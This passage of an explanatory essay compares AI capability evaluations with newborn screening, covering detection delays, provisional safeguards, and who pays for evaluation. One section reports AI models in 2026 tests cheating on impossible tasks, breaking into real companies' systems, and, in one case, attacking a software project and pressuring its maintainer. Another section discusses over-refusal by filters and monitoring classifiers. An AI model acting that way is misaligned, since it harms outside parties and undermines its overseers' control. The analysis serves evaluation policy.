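1 − *e*^(−*k*(*y* − *T*))

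This is zero at the moment of crossing and rises as the system becomes more dangerous. Any warning from an imperfect test therefore tends to come late.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a threshold of 5 and systems that become one unit more dangerous each period. They compare a high detection rate with one a quarter as large. They then assume that testing almost stops above level 6, as it might if nobody had funded harder tests.

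| | *k* = 2 | *k* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average delay in noticing the crossing | 0.5 periods | 1.5 periods |
| Chance of never noticing it | almost none | 8% |
| Average delay if testing almost stops above level 6 | just under 0.5 periods | 1.27 periods |
| Chance of never noticing it in that case | about 10% | about 40% |

In the right-hand column, the average delay falls from 1.5 to 1.27 periods when testing gets worse, because the average includes only crossings that evaluators noticed. An organisation that judged its tests by its record of successful warnings would think the tests had improved, which is verification bias again.

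Tests just above the threshold are the most useful for detecting that a system has crossed it, because a system can pass easier tests without having crossed the threshold. But evaluators who tested only around the threshold would not see danger approaching and might have no safeguards ready. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current estimate of danger and tests of more severe abilities. They also warn that competition could cut spending on new tests. Estimates of danger would then stay accurate while systems were within the range of existing tests, but suddenly become much too low once systems exceeded it.

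The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly in practice. They leave out false positives, so their model cannot be used to estimate how many false alarms extra testing would cause. They also treat each test as a separate chance to detect danger, but poor scaffolding could make a system fail every test, as GPT-4 Turbo's results suggest. More tests with the same scaffolding would then do little to shorten the delay.

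## What is done while confirmation is pending

Some of the diseases that newborn screening tests for can kill a baby before a laboratory can confirm the diagnosis. Programmes therefore try to report urgent results within days, and for a few conditions doctors start treatment before they know whether the baby is ill. AI developers have similarly begun adding safeguards to models before confirming whether they are dangerous.

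### Five days for an urgent result

The federal advisory committee on newborn screening set the current time limits in April 2015. HRSA's *Newborn Screening Timeliness Goals* allow 48 hours from birth to collect the blood and, ideally, at most 24 more to get the card to the laboratory. Positive results for *time-critical* conditions, which can cause acute illness in the first days of life and need immediate treatment, are due by day five, and all other results by day seven. If collection and transport take the full three days, the laboratory has two days left for an urgent result and four for the rest.

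Hospitals nearly always collect the blood on time. The national average across 36 programmes was 97.7 per cent in 2024, according to Indiana Public Health Genetics' *Newborn Screening Data Snapshot* (2026). Most of the delay comes later. *Newborn screening timeliness quality improvement initiative* (Sontag, Miller and colleagues, 2020) followed 25 programmes that had joined a federal effort to speed up screening. Between 2016 and 2018, the median share of urgent results delivered by day five rose from 49 to 64 per cent, but the share of blood cards that arrived the day after collection stayed at about 40 per cent.

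The table combines these figures with national medians from *Learning Collaborative to Support Continuous Quality Improvement in Newborn Screening* (2025) and state results from Texas DSHS's *Texas Newborn Screening 2024 By The Numbers* and the Oregon State Public Health Laboratory's *Oregon Newborn Bloodspot Screening Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

| Step | National | Texas, 2024 | Oregon, 2025 |
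| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood collected within 48 hours of birth | 97.7% (2024) | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| Card at the laboratory within a day of collection | 41.8% (2018, 19 programmes) | 17.9% | no figure |
| Card at the laboratory within two days | 79.2% (2022) | 64.3% | 83.8% |
| Urgent positives reported by day five | 42.9% (2022) | 49.5% | no figure |
| All results reported by day seven | 86.7% (2022) | 85.9% | 97.2% |

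The 42.9 per cent for urgent results is well below the 64 per cent that Sontag and colleagues found for 2018, but their figure came from 16 programmes that had applied to join the effort to speed up screening. Reporting is voluntary and often incomplete, so neither number is exact. By either figure, a large share of urgent results are late. In Texas alone, more than 1,100 urgent positives missed the deadline in 2024.

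Weekends explain much of the delay. Suppose a baby is born on a Thursday, a nurse takes the blood on Friday, and the card arrives on Saturday. A laboratory that needs two days for its tests can report on Monday, day four, if it works through the weekend, but on Wednesday, day six, if it opens only on weekdays. In 2018, laboratories that opened seven days a week delivered 95 per cent of urgent results on time, compared with 62 per cent for those open six days and 45 per cent for those open five. Courier schedules also affect the delay. When one Oregon medical centre began sending cards on Saturdays, the share that arrived within two days rose from 60 to 86 per cent.

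Speed can conflict with accuracy. Sontag and colleagues warn that sampling before 24 hours could produce more false positives and false negatives, because laboratories have typically based their cut-offs on babies who are 24 to 48 hours old. A second-tier test removes false positives but may delay the result. Some laboratories that work at weekends hold back non-urgent positives until Monday, so that families don't get the news two days before they can speak to a specialist.

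### Treatment before diagnosis

Among 288 babies with confirmed time-critical disorders, the median result came on day 5, the first medical intervention on day 6 and the diagnosis on day 12. For 1,425 babies with less urgent disorders, the intervention came on day 13 and the diagnosis on day 20. "Intervention" here includes a phone call that changes a baby's care and even a decision to change nothing. Still, doctors usually made decisions about these babies well before diagnosis.

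Galactosaemia is one disease for which treatment also starts before the diagnosis is confirmed. A baby with the classic form cannot properly process galactose, a sugar that comes from the lactose in breast milk and ordinary formula. GeneReviews' *Classic Galactosemia and Clinical Variant Galactosemia*, a reference article for doctors, explains that the baby can develop liver damage, bleeding and other life-threatening problems within days of starting milk, and that bacterial infection of the blood and death can follow. In a survey of 270 newborns who already had symptoms, 89 per cent had liver damage and 10 per cent had a blood infection. A lactose-free diet started in the first ten days usually prevents liver failure and death, though many children treated early still have speech or learning difficulties later.

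Doctors therefore change the baby's feed as soon as the screen is positive, without waiting for the diagnostic results. Texas DSHS tells them to stop breast milk and cow's milk immediately and give powdered soy formula. The California Department of Public Health's *Provider action sheet for galactosemia* says instead that a specialist may recommend the change during confirmatory testing.

Most of the babies who change feeds do not need to. *Secondary Reporting of G6PD Deficiency on Newborn Screening* reports three years of results from Alberta, Canada, where 14 of 148,425 babies screened positive for galactosaemia. One had the classic form and one had another form that can be life-threatening. The other 12 were in no immediate danger, as nine had the much milder Duarte variant and three were false alarms.

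The rule for choosing a cut-off also applies to this decision. With two babies in danger for every 12 who are not, the feed should be changed at once if the harm prevented in an endangered baby is more than six times as bad as an unnecessary change of feed. A death is far more than six times as bad, even though interrupting breastfeeding is a burden for a mother. Waiting would also use up the time in which the diet works best. The Alberta babies were already nine days old, on average, when the laboratory reported their results.

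Doctors can still make the diagnosis after the diet starts. The diet lowers the level of the harmful substance in the blood, which could make that measurement misleading, but doctors can test the enzyme or the gene instead.

Other urgent diseases have no such harmless stopgap. Spinal muscular atrophy needs prompt treatment, but one of its main treatments is a gene therapy that doctors cannot reverse if the diagnosis is wrong, so they confirm the disease first. *Trends in the Timeliness of Spinal Muscular Atrophy Detection in US Infants* (2026) reports that in Utah the median age at treatment was 19 days for four babies with a gene pattern that usually means severe disease, and 47 days for five with a milder pattern. Screening still leads to much earlier treatment. In two German states that screened for the disease, children started treatment at 1.3 months on average, compared with 10.7 months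 for similar children in German and Austrian areas without screening.

### What false alarms do to families

The harm that the decision rule assigns to a false alarm includes its effect on parents. In *Effect of Expanded Newborn Screening for Biochemical Genetic Disorders on Child Outcomes*, Waisbren, Albers and colleagues (2003) tried to measure this effect by comparing 94 families who had had a false alarm with 81 whose baby's result was normal. Mothers in the first group scored significantly higher on a standard measure of parenting stress, and on the part of it that covers problems between parent and child. Twenty of their children (21 per cent) had been in hospital, compared with eight (10 per cent) in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Not every eligible family took part, so the results could be skewed if stressed parents were more willing to do so.

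*Psychological Effects of False-Positive Results in Expanded Newborn Screening in China* reports a similar pattern. After a false alarm, 39 per cent of mothers worried about their child's future development, compared with 10 per cent of mothers whose baby had passed. Eight mothers in the false-alarm group, or 17 per cent, had stress scores high enough to concern a clinician, compared with none in the other group. Fathers in the two groups worried to about the same degree.

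*The health system impact of false positive newborn screening results* (Karaceper, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2016) used health records, which avoided the problem of who chooses to respond. It compared 43 children in Ontario who had a false alarm for MCADD, a disorder of fat metabolism that can cause sudden death, with 545,355 children who had passed every screen. After adjustment for differences such as birth weight, the 43 had 1.42 times as many doctor visits and 2.32 times as many hospital stays in their first year. Emergency department visits did not differ significantly.

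Anxious parents are only one possible explanation for the extra visits. Premature babies are more likely to get false alarms and also need more care, and 26 per cent of the 43 babies with false alarms were premature, compared with 8 per cent of the others. But among full-term babies, those with a false alarm still had 1.35 times as many doctor visits as those without. Some of the extra visits were probably for the diagnostic tests. Karaceper and colleagues found no significant differences after the first birthday, although 43 children are too few to rule out a moderate difference, especially in hospital stays.

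Several other studies found little or no lasting effect. Chudleigh and Holder (2024), in *Psychosocial Impact of False-Positive Newborn Screening Results*, reviewed 24 papers and found mixed results. Parents often described the wait for a diagnosis as very distressing. In a French study of false alarms for cystic fibrosis, however, parents' stress returned to the national average within three months. In a Canadian study, anxiety and distress were no higher than in a comparison group two months after the birth or a year later. Another Canadian study, which covered several diseases, found no significant difference in mothers' stress four to six months after a true alarm, a false alarm or a normal result. A Dutch study found more negative emotions at four months but no sign that parents saw their child as more fragile.

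Parents' distress during the wait is well established. The evidence for lasting harm is inconsistent and seems stronger for metabolic disorders than for cystic fibrosis. A small group of parents may be affected for longer. In one American study of cystic fibrosis, 8 per cent changed their plans for further children after a false alarm and 22 per cent were unsure. Programmes can reduce some of this harm without changing a cut-off. Parents who heard the final result by telephone were more likely to misunderstand it than those who heard it in person, and parents who knew more about screening were less anxious.

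### Provisional safeguards for AI models

Two AI developers took precautions of this kind in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached this threshold. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could no longer do so for Opus 4.

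Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), its published account of the models' testing, reports one of the results behind this decision. In a small trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on average, and those with only the internet scored 25 per cent, an uplift of about 2.5 times. That is below the fivefold effect that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of a meaningful minimum, but too large to dismiss.

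The protections consisted of automatic filters, which checked conversations for help with such weapons and blocked it, and more than 100 security measures, which made the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic gave practical reasons for acting early. Evaluations take longer as models approach a threshold, so waiting for a firm answer would delay releases. The company would also learn from using the protections how to improve them and make them less of a nuisance to users. It said it might remove or adjust them if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

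In July 2025, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its definition of "High" capability. OpenAI treated the system as High anyway, as a precaution. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and could ban users who tried to misuse it. It also monitored conversations in two stages. A fast classifier picked out those about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judged whether they were dangerous.

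Filters like these also block some harmless requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested an earlier version of the company's filters on 5,000 ordinary conversations. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. If the increase was real, it would mean 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations, nearly all of them false alarms, because very few people are trying to build weapons. The filters also added about 24 per cent to the cost of running the model.

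An average over all users can also hide a high refusal rate for a few. If one conversation in 100 were about biology and all the extra refusals occurred there, the filters would block 38 per cent of biology conversations. That is an extreme case, but researchers who work on vaccines or infectious diseases are bound to be refused more often than other people. Companies can reduce the problem by exempting users whose identity and work they have checked.

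In cybersecurity, restrictions can hurt defenders. CSIS notes that Hugging Face, after OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026, used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. CSIS therefore recommends safeguards aimed at the barrier that AI is weakening, such as controlled access to the models best at hacking, so that defenders can still use them.

### Can precaution replace measurement?

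A company that has already added safeguards has less reason to find out whether they were necessary. A full evaluation is expensive, and it has no practical value to a company that would keep the safeguards whatever the result. Each new model is also likely to be more capable than the last, so "we cannot rule it out" could become the permanent answer. Users would then continue to put up with the drawbacks of the safeguards, and nobody would learn whether the company's first-stage tests were any good.

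The company can reply that this is a sensible use of limited time. If the safeguards impose little burden, it may be better to put the effort into testing for the next, more dangerous threshold. Anthropic did this with Opus 4 and ruled out the need for its next level of protection. A company can also continue investigating after taking precautions. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra safeguards and later concluded that the model was below the critical level.

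Screening for galactosaemia suggests how to keep a precaution from becoming permanent by default. Affected children have to avoid milk products for life, so without diagnostic tests, most of the babies who screened positive in Alberta would have faced that restriction unnecessarily. This burden creates pressure to confirm the result. An AI company faces no such pressure from its users, who rarely know which refusals come from a provisional safeguard. It could create that pressure by announcing, when it adds the safeguard, which tests would justify removing it and when it will report the results.

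The AI precautions are less reliable than soy formula, which keeps lactose out of a baby's diet. Determined users sometimes find ways around a filter. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, confirmation has to come before release, because the developer can't add a safeguard later to copies that people have already downloaded.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The US government imposed a much heavier measure on 12 June 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned 19 days later, on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the episode and adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

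It is unclear whether a test result prompted the withdrawal. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. But according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), officials were still refusing in early November to give details of how the arrangement worked.

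Without those details, outsiders cannot judge whether the withdrawal was a reasonable precaution. If a test had found a serious danger, time to investigate might have been worth 19 days without the models. If there was no such result, it is hard to say what the government was waiting to confirm, or what had changed by 1 July. A doctor who stops a baby's milk can name the result that led to the decision and the test that could reverse it.

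### Evaluations that caused harm outside the test

Confirming a newborn's diagnosis usually means taking another sample, which carries little risk, but a full evaluation of a dangerous AI model can endanger other people. To find the limits of what a model can do, testers may switch off its safeguards and give it powerful tools. The model is then less restrained than it will be after release, and the public version's filters don't protect anyone during the test.

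In 2026, models from several companies entered real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. There had been warnings, according to a timeline cited by CSIS. Some weeks earlier, models in training had cheated on tasks that were accidentally impossible, and OpenAI noticed only when the cheating caused an outage. The company fixed the immediate faults and resumed training, but related behaviour returned within days.

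Anthropic's four incidents had a different cause. The company told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide their actions. CNN reported another case, involving a Meta model (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), and The Indian Express reported that Google's models entered three companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

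Government testers at the AI Security Institute also had an incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test and pressured its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

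Testers can reduce the danger by cutting models off from the outside world. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October 2026 after finding that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites. But a test without internet access is more likely to miss dangerous abilities that depend on it. CSIS accepts some loss of realism and argues that tests should not perfectly reproduce sensitive systems such as classified networks. It wants Congress to pay for secure practice networks, where a model could attack realistic targets that belong to nobody. These networks would still need reliable isolation, which failed in OpenAI's evaluation.

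## Who pays for confirmation

Confirmation costs much more per case than screening, and a different party often has to pay for it. Nearly every American newborn gets the blood test, whatever the family can afford. If the result is positive, the state, an insurer or the parents may pay for the diagnostic tests. For AI models, there is no settled arrangement for who pays for either the screen or the full evaluation.

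### Fees for the blood test

Most states charge a fee for each baby. *Who pays for newborn screening?*, a page from the federal institute for child health research (NICHD), explains that hospitals and birthing centres either bill for screening separately or include it in their maternity charges. Health insurance often pays, and Medicaid or the Children's Health Insurance Program can pay for eligible families. States test babies whether or not they are insured. According to *The Progress and Future of US Newborn Screening*, some states charge no fee, and the fees that others charge may not cover all the programme's costs.

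California's newborn screening fee was $225 in July 2024. The California Department of Public Health's *Payment and Billing* estimates that insurance covers it about 99 per cent of the time. After a home birth, the state bills the family's insurer. If the insurer does not pay, the state can recover the money through the parents' income tax.

According to HRSA, federal law also requires most private plans to cover screening for a condition, without a copayment or deductible, once the health secretary adds it to the recommended list. Some older plans are exempt. The requirement takes effect in the first plan year that starts at least a year after the secretary's decision. The secretary added Duchenne muscular dystrophy on 16 December 2025, so plans that run from January to December must cover screening for it from 1 January 2027.

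HRSA's notice refers only to "screenings" and does not extend the rule to diagnostic tests. Cancer screening suggests that this omission matters. Mark Fendrick, who campaigns for lower patient costs, told the Association of Health Care Journalists that the same part of federal law made the first test for several cancers free but did not explicitly cover the follow-up. Regulators later addressed this one cancer at a time. Advisory Board (2022) reported new rules that made a colonoscopy free for privately insured patients after a positive stool test, and a later change did the same for follow-up after an abnormal mammogram. Neither change would have been necessary if the original rule had covered diagnosis. There appears to be no similar extension for newborn blood tests, so a private plan can generally charge parents part of the cost of checking a positive result.

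### What the diagnostic tests cost

*The Combined Impact of CLIR Post-Analytical Tools and Second Tier Testing* gives a rough US price for following up on one common marker of metabolic disease. The eight laboratory tests that doctors are advised to order first could be billed at up to $660, and the family also needs at least one doctor's appointment. An insurer may negotiate a lower price, but parents who have not yet met their deductible could owe much of it.

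*The Value of Reducing Inconclusive and False-Positive Newborn Screening Results* puts the laboratory analysis of a blood spot in the Netherlands at €94. The specialist visit and tests needed to confirm a diagnosis there cost €1,024 for congenital hypothyroidism and €2,001 for maple syrup urine disease, about 11 and 21 times as much.

That is a large bill for one family but a small one if everybody shares it. New York refers about 1 per cent of babies. At that rate and at Dutch prices, confirmation would add only €10 to €20 to the cost of screening each baby. Sharing also seems fairer. If flagged families paid for themselves, most would be paying for a false alarm, because about two-thirds of the babies New York referred in 2025 had no confirmed disease.

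### Wisconsin's surcharge

In Wisconsin, a surcharge on each baby's blood collection card helps pay for confirmatory testing, treatment and counselling. Hospitals and midwives buy the cards from the state laboratory, and the rest of the price pays for the laboratory's work. Each card has cost $223 since August 2025, according to the Wisconsin State Laboratory of Hygiene's *Collection Card Ordering & Pricing*. The laboratory's page on *Newborn Screening Funding* states that the programme receives no state tax money. Under the plan in the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Newborn Screening Program Overview* (2025), about $125 of the $223 would go to the laboratory and $98 to the department.

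Wisconsin's statute, which FindLaw reprints, requires the Department of Health Services to provide necessary diagnostic services and to include money for them in the screening fee. The department's *Proposed Order to Adopt Permanent Rules* states that every child with a positive result gets a confirmatory test at a specialist centre.

Even so, the programme ran up a deficit. The fee stayed at $109 from 2010 until 2023, when the legislature raised it to $195. Treatment probably contributed more to the deficit than diagnosis, because the programme supplies special diets for life. Blood screening finds about 130 affected babies a year, but the programme now supports more than 1,500 people. The cost of their formula and other special foods has risen by as much as 20 per cent in some years.

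A high screening fee does not always cover diagnosis. When Wisconsin compared its neighbours' fees, Minnesota charged $235, while Illinois, Iowa and Michigan charged between $122 and $135. Yet Minnesota's fee covered no diagnostic services, genetic counselling or special diets.

A free newborn screen can lead to a confirmatory test that parents have to pay for. Tripp and Marisa Ware, of Colorado, paid nothing for their son's hearing screen in 2018, but an audiologist billed them $700 for the test that confirmed his hearing loss, NYCity News Service reported. They paid $700 again after their second son's screen. The Wares' case involved hearing tests and an audiologist who could bill them separately. Parents of a baby with a positive blood-spot test might pay more, less or nothing, depending on their state and insurance.

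### Follow-up that never happens

Some families may skip diagnostic testing because of the cost, but there seems to be no US figure for how many do so after a positive blood test. The National Academies report that babies, especially those from underserved backgrounds, can have delayed confirmatory testing or drop out of follow-up. They recommend that programmes record which flagged babies never reach a clinic. For some quality measures, as few as eight programmes send figures to the national database. Federal support is roughly $30–40 million a year, and more of it goes to laboratory work than to follow-up.

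The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of screening. *Quality-controlled newborn hearing screening in Ghana* describes a pilot that referred 2,051 babies for another test and lost touch with 742 (36 per cent) of them. The reasons included financial hardship, transport, stigma and a shortage of places that could make a diagnosis. The pilot did not measure how much each contributed.

Public and private insurers in Texas usually cover diagnostic testing after a positive prenatal screen. *Diagnostic Testing After Positive Cell‐Free DNA Screening for Sex Chromosome Aneuploidies* found that Texas patients with commercial insurance, and those from less deprived areas, were still more likely to have the test. This suggests that coverage alone isn't enough, and that time off work, childcare and travel may matter as well as the bill. The comparison with newborns is loose, since a pregnant woman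 may have other reasons to decline a diagnostic procedure.

Sometimes the programme itself runs out of money. *A Novel Newborn Screening Program for Sickle Cell Disease in Nigeria* reports that a hospital programme, which donors supported for its first three years, could not afford to confirm every suspected case, so 0.8 per cent of results remained indeterminate.

### The price of a full AI evaluation

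There is no standard price for fully evaluating an AI model. In 2024, METR published an example protocol for testing whether a model could carry out harmful tasks on its own. The protocol was meant to take a small team about a month, on a budget of a few million dollars. It covered only one kind of danger, and the figure is no longer current. By comparison, Active Site's laboratory trial in biology cost $1.9 million.

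METR's protocol also shows why costs rise as models improve. It recommends that the computing budget for each task be at least twice the cost of paying a human to do it. If a skilled person costs $100 an hour (an invented wage), the minimum budgets are as follows.

| Length of task for a person | Computing budget for one attempt |
| --- | --- |
| 2 minutes | $7 |
| 8 hours | $1,600 |
| 128 hours | $25,600 |

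Results vary between attempts, so testers have to repeat each task. Ten tasks of the longest kind, with five attempts at each, would need a budget of $1.28 million. A model might not use the whole budget, but testers have to be able to pay for all of it. Testers need longer tasks to find the limits of stronger models, so the budget grows with the models' abilities even if computing prices stay the same.

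Chris Canal, the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, described another cost to Axios in July 2026. He had been asked to build a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean paying $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each flaw, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Thirty flaws would cost $1.5–3 million before any testing began.

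Money alone does not give testers enough time with a model or enough access to it. Some testers told Axios that they now had days rather than weeks with a model before its release. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers, and usage limits kept them from running large tests.

### Who pays the evaluators now

Developers pay for their own internal testing, while governments and donors pay for much of the outside work. METR relies mainly on donations, with some money from Britain's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That would pay for about 24 evaluations at $3 million each, although METR also has to fund its research and other work.

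METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts a significant amount of free model use. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an organisation that audits AI developers, took no payment for an audit of Google DeepMind. AVERI also refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives, according to the report, but accepts credits for using the models of six companies. Free model use makes testing affordable, but it also leaves evaluators partly dependent on the companies they evaluate, especially as computing becomes a larger share of the cost.

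In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to its own employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplied equipment and workspace. If METR's policy on company money applies here, METR's donors pay the team's salaries. This arrangement would fit the principle in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

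Anthropic has also made a much larger agreement with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Accenture is a less detached evaluator than METR because it also helps businesses adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

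In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. METR's policy should rule out a fee, but the other three have their own agreements, so the same may not apply to them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

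### What the EU and New York require

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to give outside evaluators appropriate access, information and time, along with adequate resources, according to Charnock and colleagues. "Appropriate" can mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, so the requirement is open to dispute. Developers were not generous with time before the paper appeared in January 2026. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the longest assessments that Charnock and colleagues describe exceed 20 working days.

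The Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models affects who bears these costs. The company itself compares the new model with the older one, and a favourable result saves it trouble and possibly money.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the state charge developers for a different purpose. It requires large developers to share the cost of administering the law. A large developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

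The charge pays for a new state office that handles the companies' disclosures and incident reports, but it does not create a fund for testing models. Developers have to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators were involved, but the state does not do the confirmation itself. The provision is still a useful precedent because every large developer pays a share, whether or not its models look dangerous. It does not specify whether the shares should depend on revenue, the number of models or something else.

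### How payment changes the incentive to flag

Parents who have to pay for diagnostic tests may skip them, but they do not choose the laboratory's cut-off. An AI developer that sets its own cut-off can avoid the expense of follow-up tests earlier, by choosing a screen that rarely flags anything.

Suppose a company screens ten models. A strict cut-off would flag six for full evaluation and a lenient one would flag two, so choosing the lenient cut-off avoids four evaluations. Each evaluation costs $3 million and delays a release by a month, which costs the company another $5 million in lost profit. The table shows what the company gains under different arrangements, with all the figures invented.

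| Who pays for full evaluations | Saved on evaluations | Saved by avoiding delay | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The flagged developer | $12m | $20m | $32m |
| Five developers, sharing the actual cost equally | $2.4m | $20m | $22.4m |
| All developers, through a levy fixed in advance | none | $20m | $20m |
| The public | none | $20m | $20m |
| Donors | none | $20m | $20m |

Charging only flagged developers creates the worst incentive. But developers would still gain most of the same benefit from avoiding a flag under the other arrangements, because the evaluation takes just as long whoever pays for it. A regulator could remove the gain from avoiding delay by making every model wait equally long before release, though this would also hold up harmless models. Alternatively, the regulator could let developers release models with provisional safeguards while testing continued, as Anthropic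 did with Claude Opus 4, unless they planned to publish the weights.

A few million dollars may be too little to influence the largest developers. Heim and Koessler estimated the computing cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations at about $70 million, so a $3 million evaluation would add only about 4 per cent. The expense is more likely to influence a smaller developer, or a company that has to evaluate many versions of a model for several dangers. This comparison also leaves out the cost of delay.

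A company also has reasons to want an accurate screen, since a disaster could ruin its reputation and expose it to lawsuits. But most of the harm would fall on other people, and investigators might never trace an attack to a particular model. The RAISE Act adds only a modest deterrent, with fines of at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, about the price of one evaluation. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own safety framework, but it sets the thresholds in that framework, so a lenient cut-off that it had openly adopted might break no rule.

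Another defence of charging flagged developers is that whoever creates a danger should pay to investigate it. The principle makes sense for pollution, where a factory can lower its bill by polluting less. A developer can lower its bill by building a safer model, but also by choosing an easier test or making less effort to draw out the model's abilities. Having an outside body set the cut-off and run the screen would reduce this risk, though the developer could still influence the result by limiting the testers' access.

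With a levy on all developers, the amount a company pays does not depend on its test results. The levy could depend on revenue or computing power, which a company cannot change by adjusting a safety test. Under Wisconsin's surcharge, hospitals likewise pay the same amount for each card whatever the result. Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested that AI companies could pool money for audits. A separate body would have to distribute the money, because companies could otherwise favour the evaluators they found easiest to please.

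Those who pay a levy will still try to keep it low. *WHA Urges Senate and Assembly Health Committees to Rein in Newborn Screening* (2025) describes the Wisconsin Hospital Association's request that legislators return the fee to $195 and block automatic increases. AI developers would have similar reasons to resist. Companies with few dangerous models may also consider it unfair that a levy makes them subsidise companies with many.

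If the government pays for confirmation, flagged developers aren't charged and testing doesn't depend on their voluntary contributions. Public funding suits a service that protects everyone, but a public body with a fixed budget has its own reason to prefer a lenient screen, because every flag commits it to another expensive evaluation. The government can weaken this incentive by funding the testing body for unexpected flags and letting a different body set the cut-off. Otherwise, flagged models could wait for confirmation that nobody can afford, as some of the babies in Nigeria did.

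Donors can start work before a government has agreed on a budget, and an evaluator with many donors can keep its income even if it loses one company's favour. However, donors have no duty to pay for testing every flagged model, may prefer other projects, and cannot make a company cooperate. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. In December 2026, Apollo Research said that OpenAI had narrowed their four-month project, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers from Nightingale said that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

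## When a screen before full evaluation is worth having

Whoever pays for full evaluations, a cheap screen before them makes sense only if the savings from avoided evaluations outweigh the harm from missed cases. Newborn screening programmes face a related decision whenever someone proposes adding a disease, and they have had written criteria for making it since 1968.

### Criteria for adding a disease

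Max Wilson and Gunnar Jungner set out ten principles of screening that year in a monograph for the World Health Organization. The International Society for Neonatal Screening still uses them as its framework, and its *ISNS General Guidelines for Neonatal Bloodspot Screening 2025* (2025) reprints them. In substance, they are:

1. The disease is a serious health problem.
2. Doctors have an accepted treatment for it.
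3. Patients can get diagnosis and treatment.
4. The disease has a hidden or early stage that doctors can recognise.
5. A suitable test exists.
6. The public finds the test acceptable.
7. Doctors understand how the disease develops.
8. Doctors agree on whom to treat.
9. The cost of finding and treating cases is reasonable compared with other medical spending.
10. The search for cases continues indefinitely.

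The list has less evidence behind it than its reputation suggests. According to *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34*, the monograph presented the principles without citing any published papers. *Screening criteria*, an article on newborn metabolic screening, notes that Wilson and Jungner were thinking mainly of adult diseases and expected others to adapt the list, though many health systems treat it as fixed. The principles have no numerical thresholds, so two committees can apply them to the same disease and disagree.

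The US federal criterion is *net benefit*, the good that screening every newborn would do minus the harm. HRSA's *ACHDNC History Timeline* dates the current approach to January 2013, when the committee that advised on the national list adopted a decision matrix. Each member considered how large the net benefit was, how certain the evidence for it was, and whether states were ready to start. A rating of A, meaning high certainty of a net benefit, led to a recommendation. Cost-effectiveness did not usually count, contrary to Wilson and Jungner's ninth principle. The National Academies think there is a special obligation to base newborn screening on solid evidence, because states generally test babies without asking their parents.

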